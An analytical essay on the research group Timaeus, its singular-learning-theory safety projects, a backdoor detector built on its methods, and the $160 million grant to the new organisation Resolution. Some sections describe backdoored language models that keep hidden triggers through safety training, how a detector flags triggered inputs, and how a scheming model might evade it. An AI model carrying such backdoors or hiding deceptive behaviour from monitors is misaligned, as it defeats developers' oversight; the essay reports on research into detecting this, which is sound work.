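In 2024, Timaeus asked Manifund for more money to move from understanding small networks to working on immediate safety problems. It proposed four projects, with submission dates between early 2025 and September 2025. Hoogland reported on all four in August 2026.

| Project | Aim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding-based evaluation | Test how a model reaches its answers as well as whether they are right | Not published as planned; some ideas went into the paper on compressibility |
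| Backdoor detection | Use the LLC restricted to particular data to find hidden triggers | Not built by Timaeus; others completed a similar project |
| Simplicity and deception | Explain why safety training may hide bad behaviour instead of removing it | Became the position paper by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues; applied work continues in *Patterning* |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | Study how long prompts full of examples change the way a model computes its answers | Not done |

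The evaluation project, which Timaeus called "singular psychometrics", got furthest. It aimed to use the LLC to distinguish a model that had memorised a test from one that had learned the underlying skill. In an earlier update, Hoogland expected to finish by the end of March 2025. He later explained that other researchers had independently taken up some of the main ideas, including item response theory, a way to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. This made the project less valuable, and the team didn't publish it.

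The project on simplicity and deception started from an experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who trained a backdoor into a language model and then tried to train it out. The model kept the bad behaviour but learned a more specific trigger for it. Timaeus planned to study this with restricted LLCs. The position paper discusses the problem, and *Patterning* tests a related idea on brackets, but neither applies the LLC to a model like Hubinger's.

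In place of the jailbreaking project, Hoogland points to *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026), which studies related questions about steering a model's behaviour. The paper warns that people could use such methods to search for harmful prompts as well as to test for safety.

The 2024 funding shortfall only partly explains why Timaeus didn't complete all four projects. Open Philanthropy's much larger grants arrived in January 2025, before most of the planned submission dates, so the team's changing priorities probably mattered at least as much. Research plans normally change over two years, but a donor who paid for four practical tests of the theory would have received useful related papers and none of the tests.

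The 2024 application described a fifth project, which had already begun with the Gradient Institute. It would measure how easily further training can reverse safety training in models of about 7 billion parameters. That question matters to developers who release their models' parameters, but Hoogland's closing report doesn't mention the project.

### The backdoor detector

Hoogland doesn't name the independent project that succeeded at detecting backdoors, but his description fits *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), by Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, three computer scientists at the University of Melbourne. None of them lists an affiliation with Timaeus, although they build directly on its Bayesian influence function.

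Their detector needs the trained model and a small set of inputs on which the model is known to behave normally. It works in four steps:

1. Use SGLD to disturb the model's parameters many times.
2. Each time, record the loss on the trusted inputs and on the model's own answer to the new input.
3. Calculate how strongly the new input's losses correlate with those of the trusted inputs.
4. Flag the new input if the correlation is weak.

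For example, an image classifier may answer "aeroplane" because it has recognised wings, or because a small checkerboard added to the image has triggered a backdoor. The backdoor response depends on different parameters, so the loss on that image should correlate less with the losses on ordinary pictures of aeroplanes.

Keenan and colleagues tested their detector on image models with seven kinds of attack and four datasets. It scored an average of 0.93 on a standard measure of how well defences work, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. In language models, its AUROC was consistently at least 0.98, which means it would rank a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random normal one at least 98 per cent of the time. It also worked on models that attackers had trained to disguise their internal activity, where methods that inspect this activity fail.

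These strong results come from people with no obvious stake in Timaeus. They show that a tool developed from SLT can be useful for a safety problem, but they are weaker evidence for the theory itself, because Keenan and colleagues' explanation doesn't use the LLC or the free energy formula. They argue that a hidden backdoor has to depend mostly on directions in which the parameters can change without affecting normal answers, since otherwise ordinary tests would reveal it. Their proof approximates the loss by its curvature, and under that approximation the method is equivalent to a classical influence function with the usual correction.

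The detector also doesn't test Timaeus's 2024 prediction that the LLC restricted to particular data would respond to a backdoor. Both measurements come from losses recorded during SGLD, but the LLC uses an average and the detector uses a correlation.

Backdoors are also a substitute for the problem that most worries alignment researchers, which is models that become deceptive on their own. Keenan and colleagues study backdoors because nobody can reliably obtain such models. A scheming model might use much of the same machinery for its honest and dishonest answers, in which case the correlation could stay high.

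### Adoption and cheaper methods

Neither Timaeus in its papers nor Hoogland in the closing report names a frontier developer that has adopted susceptibilities, the BIF or patterning. UK AISI has worked with Timaeus but doesn't train frontier models.

Large companies want tools for some of the same problems. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes three signs that a language model has a backdoor. The first is an unusual attention pattern, which appears when the trigger words draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt. A developer can observe attention while the model runs, without sampling thousands of nearby parameter settings.

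The evidence on whether the SLT methods beat those that need less compute is mixed. The backdoor detector did better than the methods Keenan and colleagues compared it with. In the image tests, the BIF beat EK-FAC only on the smaller datasets, and it was slower. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that a much simpler method, which compares the model's internal representations of examples, was better than classical influence functions at finding poisoned training examples once there were several kinds of trigger. The study didn't test the BIF, so the result may not carry over, but a developer would want to see this kind of comparison.

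Patterning takes the most compute of the three. Training the small language model took the equivalent of about 15 million forward passes (runs of the model on one piece of text). Measuring the susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 7.7 billion, roughly 500 times as many, and covered only enough text for about 4,000 of the original 50,000 training steps.

Wang and Murfet expect measuring susceptibilities to take less compute relative to training as models get larger. If developers divide compute efficiently between model size and data, training compute grows with the square of the model's size, while the compute needed to measure a fixed set of examples grows only in proportion to it. But in the induction experiment, researchers measured the training text token by token, and larger models train on more text. If researchers had to measure the same share of that text, measurement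 compute would also grow with the square of the model's size and would stay at about 500 times training compute. They would then need a shortcut, such as a second model trained to predict the susceptibilities, which Wang and Murfet suggest but have not yet demonstrated.

### Preventing harm or removing it

Timaeus has an answer to the complaint about cost. In a comment recommending another project, Hoogland worried that much of the harmful structure in models is hard to remove after training. If so, he argued, preventing it is much better than treating it afterwards, and a method that shapes the network during training may be worth paying for even if cheaper tools can inspect the finished model.

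Hubinger's experiment supports the first part of this, since further training failed to remove the backdoor. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also cite studies in which people easily undid the safety training of language models, which suggests that this training changes models only shallowly. The induction experiment shows that changing the training data can stop a particular structure from forming, at least in a tiny model.

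But that experiment also shows why prevention could be difficult. Researchers could easily target induction heads because they knew what these heads were and which text produced them. The models without induction heads were also worse at predicting ordinary text. A harmful structure might share parts with useful ones. For example, a model that can explain how fraud works has learned much of what it would need to commit fraud.

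Developers can also try to prevent harmful structure by removing harmful text before training. Wang and Murfet argue that this may fail because one pattern can be spread over many examples that each look harmless, and that susceptibilities could find those examples. That would be an advantage, but *Patterning* doesn't compare the two approaches.

Others are also working on prevention by shaping networks during training, but without relying on SLT. Hoogland mentions the interpretability company Goodfire, the researcher Neel Nanda, and gradient routing, a technique that controls which parts of a network learn from which data. He thinks gradient routing has shown that small independent teams can make progress in this area. SLT may still offer a better way to decide what to change in a network.

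## What did the $160 million grant of 2026 pay for, and what does it show about the early grants?

The grant paid for a new alignment organisation, Resolution, where SLT is one of several research areas. Neither Resolution nor Coefficient Giving has published how much of the money will go to SLT. The early donors to Timaeus can fairly claim that they spotted people whom a much larger funder later backed, but the size of the grant is poor evidence that the theory works.

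### The merger

In June 2026 the leaders of Timaeus and part of UK AISI's alignment team announced a nonprofit called Sequent, which they later renamed Resolution. Of the seven founders, Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi came from Timaeus, and Geoffrey Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau came from UK AISI.

Irving leads the research. He had been UK AISI's chief scientist and had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, where he helped establish the practice of training language models on people's judgments of their answers. Murfet had given up a tenured post in mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. Holness-Tofts had led strategy and operations for UK AISI's grant programme, the Alignment Project, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*.

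The founders wanted 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley and the rest in London, Melbourne and elsewhere. A few research directors will choose their own direction, culture and staff, and report to Irving. Resolution hopes this structure will preserve what makes small teams work well. It also gives Irving, whose own research is mostly on other subjects, authority over the group that used to run itself as Timaeus.

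### Why the founders wanted one large organisation

The founders believe that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies train their largest models. They also believe that superintelligence could arrive within a few years. Separate groups that share ideas every six months would do so only a few times in that period. A large organisation can also spread the cost of security over many projects, and AI companies may demand good security before they give outsiders their newest models. The founders added, "more crassly", that one large organisation is easier for donors to fund.

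The founders' main reason was automation, since by 2026 AI agents could run experiments and the best models had begun to produce new mathematics. They think theory makes it easier to tell real progress from apparent progress, because researchers can check proofs as well as test predictions. They admit that models still lack the judgment to decide which theorems are worth proving, and that automation may not work in time.

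Irving gave another reason for caution in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast. He said a mistake in alignment research could produce a model that seems fine until it is too powerful to correct, whereas a mistake in capabilities research produces a weak model, which the developer eventually notices and fixes.

Automation could help SLT research or worsen its main weakness. Researchers could use cheap agents to repeat experiments on many more networks. But they could also use them to measure hundreds of quantities and explain whichever ones happened to change, which is already a problem in the work on developmental stages.

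### Where SLT fits

Resolution's launch announcement names five areas of interest, some of which it may leave to other organisations:

- Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise systems more capable than the people. In debate, for example, two models argue opposite sides before a judge.
- Learning theory, which includes SLT, other theories of deep learning and computational mechanics.
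- Heuristic arguments, which aim to explain what a model knows and to estimate the chance of rare behaviour without a full proof.
- Game theory, which includes agent foundations.
- Personas, the clusters of related traits that models pick up from human text.

Irving's list for 80,000 Hours was slightly different and added complexity theory and philosophy. He also said the areas need not be the same size, so dividing $160 million by the number of areas would not give a sensible estimate of SLT's share.

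Resolution writes that SLT might provide "the knobs", meaning when to intervene in training, but not the settings, meaning what behaviour to aim for. In the bracket experiment, for example, Wang and Murfet had to decide for themselves that checking the nesting was the better rule. Choosing the behaviour is easy with brackets, but it may be the harder part of the problem for a model that gives advice on medicine or war. Resolution hopes that scalable oversight will help with that choice.

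Learning theory is supposed to help scalable oversight in return. If honest argument is the best strategy for both models, a debate may be safe in principle, but it is useless if ordinary training never reaches that strategy. Resolution wants learning theory to predict which strategies training will reach. This depends on the less well-supported claim that SLT can predict where gradient descent goes.

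Irving does take this part of the work seriously. When 80,000 Hours asked which technique he would bet on, he named a combination of personas, learning dynamics and scalable oversight. His opinion deserves some weight because he had worked with Timaeus and knew its research well, but learning dynamics is a broader subject than SLT.

The grant also supports agent foundations, the kind of research that SLT's supporters used to contrast with SLT. By early September Resolution had set up a five-person agent foundations team that includes Scott Garrabrant, one of the inventors of logical induction. Gillen explains in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that they will continue in the spirit of MIRI's old team, with projects on concepts, trust and legitimacy, and the foundations of game theory. Because the $160 million pays for both testable theory and agent theory, it can't be a verdict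 that the first has beaten the second.

Gillen, who is on the team, has reservations that seem to conflict with the reasons for the grant. He thinks the team's work, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and he gives higher priority to delaying superintelligence. He also worried that Resolution's work on automation might speed up AI capabilities, though his best guess is that it won't. He asks readers not to treat the team's arrival as an endorsement of everything else at Resolution.

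### The terms of the grant

Resolution announced the grant in the second week of July, according to Pirate Wires (2026), a news site. Resolution gives these terms:

- Coefficient Giving committed $108 million as a base.
- Another $52 million depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs".
- The base includes a small budget for grants to other alignment researchers and to shared services that the field relies on.
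- Coefficient Giving is the only funder to start with.

Confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation, which must therefore have taken place by the end of May, probably before the public launch. At the launch the founders said they wanted to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, so the base alone met their goal and the full amount exceeded it.

The money will mainly buy people and computing. Resolution promises salaries well above nonprofit and university levels, and will spend heavily on running AI models that help with the research. It will run small and medium-sized experiments but no large training runs. At the monthly rate Timaeus budgeted for in 2024, the base funding would last more than a century. The funder evidently paid for something quite different from a continuation of Timaeus.

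Neither side has said how long the money should last. The published conditions for the extra $52 million concern growth, so Resolution could apparently receive it by hiring well and needing more computing, whatever its research finds. That is reasonable for an organisation that wants to publish negative results, because a condition that rewarded success would discourage publishing them. But it also means that receiving the full $160 million would not be evidence that the research had gone well.

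Resolution has grown quickly. According to a recruitment notice in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* around early August, it had secured an office, was approaching 30 staff and wanted a chief operating officer, whose duties would include raising "the next OOM of funding" (roughly ten times as much). Resolution's announcements between June and early September cover money, hiring and plans. They report no research results, though it would be unfair to expect any after three months.

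### Coefficient Giving's reasons

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives two main reasons for making larger grants more quickly. Transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and a wave of new donations may reach the field. Because organisations need time to hire and plan, the funder wants them to grow now so they can use the later money well. It wants to "bet big from the start" where it has "high conviction", and gives Resolution as its example.

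Coefficient Giving describes the grant, its largest ever for AI safety, as support for "a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving scaling rigorous alignment research". The description doesn't mention SLT or Timaeus. Coefficient Giving may well have thought highly of both, since it had funded Timaeus the year before under its old name, but it gives no opinion of the theory in its published explanation.

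Resolution's grant was large even by Coefficient Giving's new standards. It nearly equals the $168 million the funder committed to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in all of 2024. The funder committed $351 million in 2025 and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026.

Coefficient Giving has also shortened its investigations. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator, though Coefficient Giving doesn't say whether that was true of Resolution's. Its 2016 review of MIRI was far more thorough and led to a much smaller grant. The quicker process helps if time is short, and the funder already knew some of the people at Resolution. But outsiders can learn much less from the decision, because they have no reviews or stated criticisms to check.

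### Manifund's 53-fold return

Manifund has used the grant to estimate what its first donation to Timaeus would be worth if Timaeus had been a start-up. It credits Timaeus with 20 per cent of the $160 million, or $32 million, and divides this by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023, which gives a 53-fold return. At that rate, the $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors would have grown to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund had spent on all its regranting.

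Counting only the $108 million that Resolution is sure to receive lowers the return to 36-fold and the value of the stake to about $5.15 million, roughly the whole regranting budget. The 20 per cent matters just as much:

| Funding counted | Share credited to Timaeus | Return | Value of Manifund's $143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $160 million | 50 per cent | 133-fold | $19.1 million |
| $160 million | 20 per cent | 53-fold | $7.6 million |
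| $108 million | 20 per cent | 36-fold | $5.15 million |
| $160 million | 10 per cent | 27-fold | $3.8 million |
| $108 million | 10 per cent | 18-fold | $2.6 million |

Timaeus would need credit for about 14 per cent of the full grant, or 20 per cent of the base, for the stake to match the regranting budget. Manifund calls its 20 per cent figure conservative because about half the founders came from Timaeus. The founder count supports that, but Coefficient Giving named only Irving when it explained the grant. Nobody knows how much Irving or Timaeus could have raised without the other.

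The calculation also leaves out dilution. Manifund assumes that donors bought the same fraction of Timaeus every year, so the 53-fold figure is the growth in the value of the whole organisation. But when a start-up issues new shares to raise money, its earlier investors own a smaller part of it. If donors had bought 20 per cent each year, the rounds of 2024, 2025 and 2026 would have reduced the 2023 donors' share to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 per cent, of its original size. Their return would be 27-fold, and Manifund's stake would be worth $3.9 million, even with the full $160 million and the 20 per cent credit.

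None of these figures is correct, because Timaeus never sold any shares. Manifund states its main assumptions, and the first grant looks excellent by Manifund's measure under most of them. The claim that this one grant repaid the whole regranting budget is much less certain.

Manifund (2026) has since repeated that claim in an appeal seeking $2 million to $5 million for its 2026 regranting programme. It asks donors to add 5 per cent for its own running costs, so it has a financial interest in the appeal's success. It also chose Timaeus as an example after the fact, as one of its greatest successes. A donor deciding whether to support regranting would need to know how the typical grant turned out, as well as the best ones.

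### What later funding measures

Even a correct figure would measure only how much other funders were willing to give. A start-up's high valuation is a forecast of profit, and investors lose money if the profit never comes, but a nonprofit has no such test. The $160 million is also a cost, since donors gave it up in the hope of making AI safer. Manifund's return would still be 53-fold if Resolution spent all of it and learned nothing.

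The return also rises when funders become richer or more worried. Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety grew about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, so a grantee that kept its share of that budget would have received about six times as much money without doing better research. Part of the growth from Timaeus's early grants to Resolution's must have the same cause, although it is impossible to calculate how much.

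Unlike an investor, who makes the same profit even if someone else would have bought the shares, a donor achieves something only if the money changes events. The clearest effect of Manifund's first grant was that Timaeus started earlier. Manifund argues that even three months could matter a lot, because one forecast gives the leading AI company a three-month lead when it fully automates its research. But three months gained in 2023 would help at that point only if Timaeus had stayed three months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. It may have lost some of that head start in the funding shortfall of 2024.

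The later money shows that the first donors chose people who stayed with the project for three years, published steadily and persuaded an experienced researcher to join them. Evan Hubinger and Ryan Kidd had backed the team partly because they trusted the people, and that judgment has held up well. One has to look at the experiments to find out whether they were also right about the theory.

### Dependence on one funder

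Timaeus already relied heavily on Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in 2025, and Resolution starts out entirely dependent on it. If Coefficient Giving changed its strategy, some of the best-known researchers in SLT, scalable oversight and agent foundations would face a funding shortfall at the same time.

Relying on a single large donor also has advantages. Manifund complains of "funder chicken", in which each funder holds back, hoping another will pay. Resolution avoided that and had its money in six weeks, so its leaders could spend the summer hiring instead of writing applications.

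The money comes through Coefficient Giving, but it may not all be from Moskovitz and Tuna. Coefficient Giving works closely with their foundation, Good Ventures, but it also directed more than $100 million from other donors in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025, before it changed its name (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It hasn't said whose money went to Resolution. Even if several donors contributed, they relied on one group of staff to choose the grant.

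SLT's funding now also depends on Irving and his directors at Resolution, who will decide how much it receives and need not publish the figure. Until 2025, anyone could see roughly how much funders gave Timaeus and compare it with what they gave others. If Irving and his directors lost confidence in the theory, its budget could shrink without any funder announcing a decision. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he would not move everything to one favoured area even if time looked very short, because extra spending on one area brings diminishing returns, people may still disagree about timelines until the very end, and staff work better if they don't fear sudden dismissal. This policy protects SLT to some extent, but it also protects research areas that deserve to lose money.

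Resolution plans to raise money from several sources once it has shown some success. It expects large donations from the OpenAI Foundation, and others after Anthropic goes public. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) also ties the next wave of funding to AI companies going public. These donations would make Resolution less dependent on Coefficient Giving but more dependent on fortunes made in AI. The founders stayed outside the AI companies partly because they "might need to yell" if they find only evidence that alignment is hard. Donors whose wealth rises with those companies' share prices might not welcome such a warning.

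The existing funder has a milder version of this problem. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and his and Tuna's stake was worth an estimated $500 million by November 2025. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that they moved it into a nonprofit vehicle early in 2025 to direct any large gain to philanthropy and avoid suspicion of a conflict of interest. They no longer stand to profit personally, but their giving could still grow with Anthropic's value. So far the funding hasn't visibly restrained Irving. In an interview that Reed (2026) dates to 29 June, he told 80,000 Hours that the right time to slow AI development was now or earlier. He said this before Resolution announced the grant, but probably after talks about it had begun.

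Resolution can also use some of its grant to fund outside researchers. It acknowledges that it may compete with smaller groups for experienced staff, and says it will speak up for those groups with donors. A small group might then apply to Resolution for money while Resolution wants to hire the group's best people. Resolution hasn't yet published rules for handling such cases.

### From funder to colleagues

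UK AISI funded Timaeus's work, including the joint study of compression, before members of the two groups founded Resolution. Resolution's founders say their experience of working together was one of the main reasons they joined forces. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he left UK AISI because it was better for his partner to be back in the United States.

The public record doesn't establish who at UK AISI approved the grants to Timaeus, or whether Irving, Holness-Tofts or Pfau took part. It also doesn't establish when the two groups first discussed a merger, whether any grant was still running then, or whether anyone recused themselves from a decision. Resolution's launch and grant announcements don't mention the earlier funding. The sizes of the grants to Timaeus are also unknown. The Alignment Project typically gives each project between £50,000 and £1 million, according to Business Today's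 *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, but Timaeus's money may have come from a different budget.

The order of events is not evidence of favouritism, because funders often come to admire the people they fund, and few others know enough about the subject to work with them. But UK AISI's grants and Irving's decision to join Timaeus's founders probably reflect much the same judgment by some of the same people, so they shouldn't count as two independent endorsements of the research. UK AISI could resolve most of the uncertainty by publishing the dates and amounts of its grants to Timaeus and the names of the people who approved them.
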